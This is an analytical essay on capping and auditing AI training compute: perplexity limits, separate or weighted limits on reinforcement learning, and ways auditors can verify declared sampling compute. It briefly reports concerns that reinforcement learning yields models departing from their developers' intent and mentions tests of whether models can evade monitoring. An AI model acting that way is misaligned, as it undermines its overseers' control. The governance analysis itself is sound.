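In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share, and published OpenAI's figures with the proposal. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*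 (Davidmanheim, 2026).

A loss limit has an advantage over a compute cap because it does not loosen when training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to get the same model from a third of the operations, a compute cap becomes three times looser. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

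But reinforcement learning comes after the point at which developers measure pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this the first of three objections. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, although their losses are almost the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the figures for two more models:

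| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of this pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

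Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen its measured loss without weakening the model. The third is that limiting pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

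The scores are good evidence that a model can improve a lot while its loss stays the same. They are weaker evidence for the third objection, because OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to o3 with no limit in force, so the comparison can't show how a limit would have changed its behaviour. Anthropic is also a competitor commenting on a rival's proposal. Still, the prediction is hard to doubt, because if one of two ways to improve a model is restricted, companies have an incentive to use the other more. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training as a weakness of the proposal.

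How much they could gain that way is less certain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says it is plausible that existing pre-trained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build more capable ones despite the limit. The paper also says it is unclear how far further post-training depends on better pre-training.

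Even so, they support the proposal. They think the omission makes a loss limit incomplete but not harmful, and that a first standard could lead to restrictions on post-training later. They worry more that companies will keep finding better algorithms while a limit holds, and that whoever breaks or leaves the agreement could then apply them all at once. A compute cap that didn't also restrict research would have the same problem.

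OpenAI's figures for earlier years suggest that a limit of this kind can miss most progress for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* interprets them as showing that pre-training hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress came from post-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the early figures, and the amount of test text was small.

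In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the same data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast afterwards, by about 0.156 a year. A limit on pre-training would restrict much more today than it would have in 2024.

A gradient-only count has a milder form of the same problem, since it includes part of reinforcement learning. In the worked run with a quarter kept, it includes one operation in nine. A developer near the limit would have the same kind of reason to move work into the operations that aren't counted.

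Kaplan would track loss, a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would pick up gains from reinforcement learning, but mostly once the model exists. A developer can estimate the training compute for the whole pipeline beforehand, so a compute cap is still useful alongside these measures.

### One total for all training

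The simplest design puts pre-training and reinforcement learning under one limit and counts every operation equally. A developer then gains nothing by labeling one stage as the other. It can put its compute wherever it expects the most improvement, much as it would without a cap.

In practice, this makes reinforcement learning easy to fit under a cap. With a total of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could make room for the whole worked run, including the judge, by cutting pre-training by about 12%. If reinforcement learning improves the model more than the last eighth of pre-training does, the developer will make that trade, and the cap will allow a more capable model than its drafters expected from pre-training alone. Drafters should therefore base the cap on the best mixture of stages that fits within it, because a scaling law for pre-training alone would lead them to set it too high.

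A single limit on total training compute works badly for models that already exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. If earlier compute counts toward the limit, nobody could legally train either model further, even to repair a dangerous flaw. If earlier compute is excluded, a developer could add 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to a strong model, enough for almost nine of the worked runs.

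A fixed cap also loosens as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in eighteen months what takes about 5 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is gpt-oss-120B's total. The institute imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it proposed the limits, so much of this loosening might happen before the cap applied to anyone. It also thinks the recent rate is much faster than threefold. To address this, it proposes that monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement.

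According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in the California and New York statutes. A model reported at, say, 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could actually be above that threshold if its developer didn't count the compute used for sampling.

### A separate limit for post-training

A separate limit solves the problem of existing models. The developer may use up to a fixed amount of new compute to repair or adapt a model of any size, regardless of how much compute the original training run used.

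Under the draft treaty, a new model has ten times as much room for training in general as for post-training, so its developer has an incentive to describe reinforcement learning as a late part of pre-training. A rule could define post-training as everything from the first update that uses a scored attempt onwards, whatever the developer calls it. This wouldn't cover pre-training on reasoning text from another model, as with phi-4, though the compute used to generate that text would still count towards the larger total. The limit also has to apply to the combined compute of successive stages on the same model, which the draft doesn't require.

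On the assumptions used earlier, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 0.6 and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, including sampling. A limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves room for six to sixteen such runs. To prevent a similar improvement in a model that had never had reinforcement learning, the limit would have to be close to 10²² FLOP or below it. The treaty's monitoring threshold is also 10²² FLOP, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

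Most strong models have already had a good deal of reinforcement learning, however, and the first gains take the least compute. A regulator needs to know how much another 10²³ FLOP would improve those models. It could try to measure this by training an open-weight model with up to 10²² FLOP and fitting the kind of curve that Khatri and colleagues used. But their curve predicted the results of doubling the compute, and the regulator would need to extrapolate tenfold. The curve's ceiling also changes with the training recipe. A trial like this could show that a proposed limit was too high, but not that it was low enough.

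A post-training limit becomes less restrictive over time for two reasons. Better methods get more from each operation, as with any compute cap. Better starting models also need less reinforcement learning to reach a given level of performance, as Khatri and colleagues found with a larger model. The treaty blocks the second effect by capping pre-training as well. A limit on post-training alone would loosen quickly at the pace of pre-training progress that Cotra and colleagues describe.

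Lowering the limit every year would work only for a fairly short time. Dividing 10²³ by three twice gives 1.1 × 10²², which is almost at the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100 chips could perform that many operations in about eight days at peak speed, or in a few months at the utilisation typical of reinforcement learning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100s, far more than such a run needs.

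### Charging reinforcement learning more per operation

The third design keeps one total but multiplies reinforcement learning by a weight:

charged compute = pre-training FLOP + w × reinforcement-learning FLOP

With w = 10, the worked run with everything kept would count as 1.15 × 10²⁴ and would exceed a total limit of 10²⁴ before any pre-training. Weighting is attractive because it would stop a developer from raising capability by swapping pre-training for reinforcement learning, provided that w matched the real difference in what an operation achieves. If w is too low, developers still shift towards reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, they shift away from it or relabel it. At w = 10, relabelling a reinforcement learning operation as pre-training cuts its counted compute by nine tenths, and any mistake in counting reinforcement learning is ten times as large in the total.

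The drafters would need to choose both the limit and the weight, so the design depends on whether anyone can estimate a weight that stays roughly right. There are at least three ways to attempt such an estimate from published figures.

The first uses Kaplan's scores. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten in pre-training. If that means it took ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4o, then a tenfold increase was worth about 10 points, and o1's gain of 15.5 points was worth a 35-fold increase, or 34 extra pre-training runs of GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI guesses that o1's additional training took less than a tenth of one such run, which makes the weight at least 340. If o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, its weight by the same method would be about 160. This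 method attributes some gains from longer thinking to training, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute for any of these models, so the weights could be much too high.

A second method combines two of Ord's estimates. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and 100 times as much thinking is worth about 25 times as much pre-training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is then worth about 0.35 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase, the value of one more operation at each stage falls as that stage grows. With P for pre-training compute and R for reinforcement-learning compute, the weight that leaves a developer indifferent between the two is:

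w = 0.35 × P / R

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35 |
| 10% | 3.5 |
| 35% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.35 |

The third method compares how much a model can learn from each stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training. A weight based on information would therefore be a thousandth or less. Part of the gap arises because chips do less arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning, but the weight would still be far below one after correcting for this.

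For a run in which reinforcement learning takes about a tenth as much compute as pre-training, these methods give weights of more than 340, 3.5 and less than 0.01. The first is an average over a whole stage, the second applies to the next operation, and the third concerns information, which R1-Zero's results suggest is a poor guide to capability. Better data would narrow the range but wouldn't produce a constant, because in the second method the weight changes a hundredfold between the first and last rows even though the returns to each stage follow a fixed rule.

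The returns aren't stable either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and links it loosely to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September. Less than two years later, OpenAI's pre-training began to improve quickly again. A weight fitted to OpenAI's models in 2025 would have attributed almost all progress to reinforcement learning and been out of date within months. The weight would also differ by subject, as R1-Zero's uneven results suggest.

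A drafter could let the weight fall as reinforcement learning grows, as the formula implies, but the rule would then count each operation most heavily in the first small runs and least heavily in the largest, which is odd for a rule meant to limit training. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning is riskier per operation, as Kaplan does, can get most of the intended effect by lowering the separate post-training limit. Choosing that limit also takes judgement, but it requires setting only one number, rather than an exchange rate that nobody can measure.

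## Checking a declared count when sampling runs on inference hardware

A limit works only if someone can check the figures that developers declare. An auditor can check gradient updates mostly with arithmetic and ordinary records. Sampling is harder to check because a chip performs the same calculation whether it is generating a rollout or answering a customer. Auditors can often tell that a declaration omits sampling, but they can rarely tell from the chips alone which inference was sampling, so they have to work backwards from the training data. A rule can help by counting a developer's internal inference toward the limit unless the developer shows that it had another purpose.

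### Collecting the records

An audit needs a list of all the developer's chips. For every job, it needs the chips used, the time, the model, the arithmetic precision, the tokens read and written, and the person or program that started the job. It also needs the text and scores used in each update, and the job and weights version that produced each attempt.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence needed to check its declared count. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log, and anyone with full control of the host machine can reset or alter the chip's counters. An auditor should therefore compare the developer's logs with records that other people hold, such as electricity bills, cloud invoices and chip purchases.

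Even published figures can bound a declared count. *Thomson* reports that its developers never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips and that the larger model's final training run took three weeks, so the run used at most about 185,000 chip-hours. The reported cost of under $450,000 works out to about $2.40 per chip-hour, a believable rental price. A declaration that required twice as many chip-hours would conflict with both the chip-hour limit and the reported cost.

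### Comparing operations with chip-hours

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest checking a declared run by calculating its compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's parameters, and comparing the results.

Adding up the reported stages can reveal mistakes. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model that its developers classified under the EU AI Act, gives a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours. It lists 235,000 for pre-training, 2,000 for long-context training and 4,000 for post-training, which add up to only 241,000. But the long-context stage ran for about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, or roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, which would bring the total to 249,000. The developers probably got the lower long-context figure by counting 128 machines with four GPUs each as 128 GPUs.

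An auditor should expect utilisation to differ between stages, as it did in the same report. Post-training used 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 4,000 GPU-hours, a rate of about 8% of an A100's peak speed, while the other stages averaged about 21%. *EngGPT2* attributes the low figure partly to generation.

In the worked run with everything kept, the chips were busy for 166,000 hours, but the developer might declare the updates and the judging and forget the sampling.

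| Job | Declared FLOP | Chip-hours at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 3.84 × 10²² | 36,000 |
| Judging | 6.4 × 10²² | 59,000 |
| No declared job | – | 71,000 |

More than two fifths of the chip time has no declared job. An auditor who saw only the totals would probably miss this, because the declared operations imply an average utilisation of 17%, which is normal for reinforcement learning. The auditor would find the error only by matching hours to individual jobs.

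The missing 71,000 chip-hours would be 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 1% utilisation and 7.7 × 10²² at 30%, so the hours alone aren't enough to work out how many operations are missing. The training data gives a better estimate. The developer trained on 1.6 × 10¹¹ policy-generated tokens, and generating them with 40 billion active parameters takes 1.28 × 10²² FLOP.

Chip-hours are less useful when the developer declares only part of the sampling. In the version of the run that keeps a quarter of the tokens, the developer might count only those tokens. The generating chips would then appear to have run at 1.25% utilisation instead of 5%. Other generators have run at similarly low utilisation, so the auditor would need different evidence.

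### Tracing training data to the jobs that generated it

The purpose of a computation is certain only at an update, so the auditor can take the model-written text from a sample of updates and search the log for the job that generated each piece. Text without a matching job means the log is incomplete or the text came from another company.

This finds attempts the developer trained on, but not the ones it threw away. The advantages stored with the kept attempts can sometimes show how many there were. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and p is the share of the group that was right, a right attempt has this advantage:

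a = √((1 − p) / p), so p = 1 / (1 + a²)

In the earlier example, a developer samples 512 attempts at a hard problem and trains on the five right ones and eleven wrong ones. If the algorithm calculates advantages over the whole group, each right attempt has an advantage of about +10, compared with only about +1.5 over the sixteen kept attempts. An auditor who finds an advantage of about +10 can work out that about 1% of the attempts were right and, since five were right, that the group must have had about 500. The auditor can't do this if the developer calculates advantages after discarding attempts, so a rule should require developers to log the original group size.

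Future hardware might do some of this tracing automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, including model outputs and gradients. Each receipt records how much computation the result took, so adding up the receipts for every result that contributed to the final weights would give the total. But a rejected attempt never enters an update, so its receipt could be left out of the total. To include it, the system would have to attach receipts to scores and group averages as well as to text.

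An auditor can also test the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how to estimate, from the model's token probabilities, whether particular prompts were used in reinforcement learning. Prompts that the model could already handle well leave little trace because they hardly changed the weights. The test could therefore miss many of the attempts that a sampling-inclusive count should include, and it doesn't show how many attempts the developer made at each prompt.

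### Re-running a sample of jobs

A job may appear in the log with a wrong description. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an auditor can check for this by re-running selected jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Koopmanschap and Barten found this measure in three of the eight proposed verification schemes they compared. INTELLECT-2's validators already used a version of it on rollouts by repeating some of the outside contributors' work.

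Rounding can make the same model produce slightly different numbers on different occasions, which has been an obstacle to checking. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are predictable. Results matched bit for bit when the auditor used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model across chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per forward pass. A wrongly recorded batch size usually changes the result, though not for some long prompts. A few routines for integer formats were an exception because they add numbers in an unpredictable order.

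A random sample can be small. If 1% of the logged jobs are wrong, 300 random jobs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In the worked run, regenerating 300 attempts would take about 0.002% of the compute used for sampling. Even if each re-run had to fill a batch of 300 places, the check would take about 0.6%.

Re-running is more awkward for reinforcement learning than for a finished product, because the auditor needs the exact weights that generated each attempt. If the worked run sent out new weights after every 8,192 attempts, as DeepSeek did, it would use about 1,950 versions. Storing them all at 80 GB each would take 156 TB. Some systems also change the weights during an attempt, so the log has to record which version generated each token.

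Re-running a listed job can confirm that it happened as described, but it can't reveal jobs that aren't listed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes two checks an auditor has to make: that the visible compute did what the company claims, and that no other compute is in use.

### Investigating the remainder

Some chip time will always go unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators need only show that the unverified part is too small for a violation. In the worked run, sampling and updates take 5.12 × 10²² FLOP. If the cap is 10²³ FLOP and includes sampling, it would take another 4.88 × 10²² FLOP to reach it, or about 45,000 chip-hours at 30% utilisation. If the unexplained chip time is less than that, the auditor can stop, unless there is reason to think the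 chips ran more efficiently.

Honest records often leave a lot of chip time unaccounted for. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours, including 763 for reinforcement learning, but this total covers only the versions that led to the released model. The paper openly excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the inference used for translation. If the translations became training text, a broad count should include that inference. Most of the other excluded work might not count, but all of it uses chip time.

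Chips that recompute values to save memory perform more operations than the model requires. The developer should declare this extra work even if the cap excludes it, because otherwise the auditor can't distinguish it from an undeclared job.

| Accounting error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Sampling left out | chip-hours without a job, and training text without a source |
| Discarded attempts left out | generators wrote more tokens than the log lists, or groups are smaller than the settings specify |
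| Judge calls left out | scores without a scoring job, or a supplier's invoice without a matching entry |
| Machines counted as single chips | stages don't add up to the total |
| Customer text used in training but logged only as customer service | text in an update comes from a job marked as unrelated to training |
| The same attempts counted twice | two entries with the same job identifier |

Logs aren't enough to settle every question, so Erben and colleagues also list whistleblower protection as a possible verification method. An engineer who ran the generators may know immediately why the hours don't match.

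### Telling rollouts from customer inference

If an auditor re-runs a job and every bit matches, the match proves which model wrote the text, but not what the developer wanted it for. Checking that a company runs only approved models doesn't reveal the purpose either. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that large amounts of inference on a model such as Llama 3.3 70B are probably harmless, but might not be if the outputs become good training data.

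The best sign of whether a sampling job on inference hardware is part of training is where its outputs go. A rollout goes to a scorer and then to the trainer, while an answer to a customer leaves the company. If an auditor finds a job's text in the data for a training update, that is conclusive evidence that the job was used for training. Not finding it is weaker evidence that the job wasn't, because the developer may have generated the text for training and then rejected it, or may train on a customer's conversation months later. The auditor therefore has to check again when the training data changes.

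Frequent new weights are nearly as good a sign. With 1,000 chips generating attempts, the worked run's sampling would take about three days, and new weights would arrive roughly every two minutes. A company usually keeps the same model in a product for weeks, and few other jobs would need such frequent changes, although a developer that tests each new version might come close. But a developer can sample for days from a fixed model, so unchanged weights don't show that a job was for customers.

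A company can easily log who sent a prompt, usually as an account or an API key (the code that identifies a customer's software). If the sender was an outside customer, the bill and the customer's own records are good evidence that the request was real, but they don't show what happened to the answer later. A company's own staff may also use its public product for research, and Lifland warns that an auditor would have to check for AI research done through externally deployed models, including those of other companies.

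How the generator runs can also suggest training. *What Broke & Why* notes that a generator for reinforcement learning, unlike software that serves customers, has to preserve the policy's probabilities. A generator that stores every token's probability and makes sixteen attempts at each prompt looks like part of a training run. But customers also request several answers to one question, and some use token probabilities.

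Measurements from outside the chip are the least useful here. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated data to test whether the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's power use can distinguish a site that mainly trains from one that mainly runs inference. Even if the method works on real sites, a site that only generates rollouts would probably look like an inference site, because its chips are running inference.

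*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests improving such measurements by having an inspector read the code while recording the power use, then checking later that the pattern hasn't changed. This could show that a chip was still running the approved model, but not that the model's output had started going to a trainer.

| Sign of a rollout | If present | If absent |
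|---|---|---|
| Output appears in an update | conclusive | weak, because of rejected attempts and later use |
| New weights every few minutes | strong | weak, because the model may be fixed |
| Prompt comes from the developer's own software | moderate, because tests and staff tools do the same | fairly strong for outside customers, if nobody trains on the answer |
| Many attempts at one prompt, with stored probabilities | moderate | weak |
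| Power use or network traffic | weak | weak |

### Sampling at several sites

The generator doesn't have to be near the trainer. In AuroraRL, one central trainer used generators in several regions, and INTELLECT-2's contributors could join or leave during the run. The amount and timing of data transfer make this possible.

If the worked run's policy has 40 billion parameters in total, stored in 16 bits, and the run uses DeepSeek's batch sizes, a generating site has to receive 80 GB of weights about 1,950 times, or 156 TB over the whole run. All the sites together send back 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, which take up about 1.3 TB with their probabilities. A site that shared in the gradient updates would, by the standard method, have to send 80 GB of gradients for each of 31,250 updates, or 2,500 TB, and receive about as much. Late gradients would also hold up the update, whereas late weights make a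 generator's attempts slightly out of date.

Newer methods let training machines exchange gradients less often, so distance between them no longer reliably prevents pre-training either. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training over ordinary internet connections and focuses on pre-training because it is harder to distribute than reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

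Running sampling on inference hardware weakens one of the more practical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. An inspector could then confirm, without reading any code, that a group wasn't part of a large training run. This works much less well for sampling than for gradient updates, which need the fast connections. An inspector who relied on it could therefore classify a site that generates samples as unrelated to training and leave its operations out of the count. The error would be visible in the trainer's records, which would include attempts from a site with no declared sampling.

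The legal definition of a cluster should therefore depend on what the chips do together as well as how fast they are connected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reproduces the draft treaty's definition, which covers chips in the same place and chips with links faster than 25 gigabits per second. It also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", which would include a distant rollout generator with a slow connection. The institute has since proposed counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would bring more small sites into the register.

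The trainer is the best starting point for the auditor because every attempt used in an update has to arrive there. Attempts that a generating site rejects may never leave it, so the auditor also needs that site's logs.

### Verified compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for keeping such records. An AI company would log every job, classify the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them.

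Each log entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for inference, whether for customers or for the company itself, would add the model, the number of tokens and a field labelled "Feeds into training?" Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Customer conversations that the company trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them, appear separately from other customer inference.

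The example company uses 64% of its compute for research on AI capabilities and another 2% for customer inference that it later trains on, so 66% counts as capability work. It uses 19% to serve other customers.

An auditor of a training-compute cap would most want the log's training field, because it connects a generating job to the data it produced. But a company may decide to train on a conversation long after it takes place, so the log needs to allow corrections and keep the date of each change.

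The published totals alone wouldn't be enough to apply a cap in FLOP, because they measure chip-hours, adjusted for chip type, and sampling uses many more chip-hours per operation than updates do. The job records behind the totals, with models and token counts, would make it possible to convert the chip-hours to FLOP.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak against a company with a strong reason to misreport. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, though this is an estimate for a proposed system and has not been measured. How far a company could exceed a limit also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If capability research is limited to 15% of compute, an error of 6% of all compute could mean a true share of 21%, two fifths more than allowed. An error of 6% of the declared share would mean a true share of only about 16%.

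Even a good estimate of company-wide totals is too coarse to enforce a cap on individual models. A company with a million chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year on 6% of them at 5% utilisation. That is almost a thousand times the draft treaty's post-training limit. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, similarly expects totals, such as the split between training and inference, to be inadequate for detecting hidden AI development, and wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. The disclosures could still support a cap if the auditor used the logs to trace particular runs, as described above, and the totals to look for missing chips.

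### Limiting all capability research

Dean and Larsen also propose a different kind of limit, which would cover all compute used to make models more capable, including experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Sampling would count toward this limit whether it was classed as training or inference. An auditor also wouldn't have to decide which run a judge call belonged to, or whether an abandoned run had influenced the final model.

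The limit would also be much broader than a training-compute cap. If final training runs take about a tenth of research spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, most of the work it restricts would fall outside such a cap. Larsen and Dean want this because it slows the discovery of better methods. In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year, though they are "not very confident in any given detail".

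The difficult boundary is now between research that improves capabilities and research that doesn't. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it precisely. They would count any research that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and would have companies describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those the companies had classified as something else. Reinforcement learning that makes a model more honest, for example, might also make it more useful. An auditor would have to judge that from the project's purpose and results, which is harder than counting tokens.

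A percentage also doesn't limit the size of any model. If a company doubles its chips, the same 15% gives it twice as much research compute, and it could spend much of that on one large run. A regulator worried about very large models would still need a cap on each run. Adding a limit on capability research would be useful because it would cover sampling that the company had assigned to the wrong run or to no run.

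### Who has to prove what inference was for

A rule could count inference toward the cap only if the auditor proves that it contributed to training. This would protect ordinary business, and no developer would exceed the cap because a form was missing. But the developer holds the evidence, so keeping poor records would lower its declared total.

The alternative is to presume that a company's internal inference counts toward the cap unless the company shows otherwise. For example, a company might use 100 units of compute on internal inference in one month, 40 for rollouts and 60 for other purposes.

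| Rule | Evidence available | Amount counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor must prove that inference was training | auditor traces 30 of the 40 units of rollouts | 30 | 25% too low |
| Internal inference counts unless the company shows otherwise | company documents 50 of the 60 other units | 50 | 25% too high |

The errors are the same size, but the company can fix the second by keeping better records, and it has a reason to do so. That makes the presumption the better rule for internal inference. Records made at the time should be enough to rebut it, such as a benchmark's name and results, or a log linking a coding agent to an employee's task. As with evaluations, the test should be whether anyone used the output or its score in training.

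Customer inference, by contrast, should not count unless the training records or the log's training field show that the company used it in training. Customers' bills provide outside evidence of what the inference was for, and there is far too much of it to justify item by item.

A company-wide cap can include undocumented internal inference in the total, but under a per-model cap the auditor also has to assign that inference to a model. If a saved version of a policy did the inference, it can count toward that policy. Inference by some other model is harder to assign, and adding it to every current run would overstate most of the totals. The auditor may have to report it separately and check only whether it is large enough to put any run over the limit.

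The draft treaty has a much stricter presumption. Koopmanschap and Barten point to Article VII, which requires chips to be switched off, and continuously checked to confirm they stay off, if nobody can verify what they are doing. That might suit an agreement between rival governments that fear a single secret training run. It would be excessive as a national rule, because a failed log could shut down everything on the same chips, including a hospital's software.

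### Confidentiality and false accusations

Re-running a job requires its code, weights and inputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments may one day guard such information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Cankaya's system overview, still a working draft, proposes a design meant to avoid handing it over. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic and give the inspecting side only hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a sealed computer that stays on the operator's site and reports only the agreed result. Cankaya would like the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

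Customers have a separate interest in privacy. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Some customers also have contracts that bar the company from keeping any of their text. For these requests, Dean and Larsen would log the number of tokens but not the transcripts, so an auditor could check how much computing was done but not what the text was for.

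An audit that starts from the training data reduces the problem, because the auditor looks only for conversations that the company trained on. The company could store a hash of each answer, and the auditor could compare it with the training text without reading the rest. This would find exact copies, but to find paraphrases the auditor would have to inspect the software that prepares training data. When re-running a batch, the auditor can also replace other customers' text with filler, because in Cankaya's experiments the content of the other requests never affected the result.

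These methods suit companies that a regulator can inspect and punish. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. A treaty between such states would need more physical inspection.

False accusations are a practical danger because technical faults can look like false declarations. If 1% of honest jobs fail to reproduce, a check of 300 jobs will produce three mismatches on average and at least one 95% of the time, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse almost everyone. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand, so that they know how often it fails, and to agree on further checks to run after a mismatch. The auditor might repeat the job, look for a wrong software version or batch size, and examine neighbouring jobs before asking for an inspection.

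The presumption about internal inference needs a similar safeguard. Counting undocumented chip-hours toward the total doesn't imply that the developer lied. If those hours put a run over the limit, the developer should have to pause the run and should get a fixed period to find the records. Penalties for a false declaration should require separate evidence that someone knew it was wrong.
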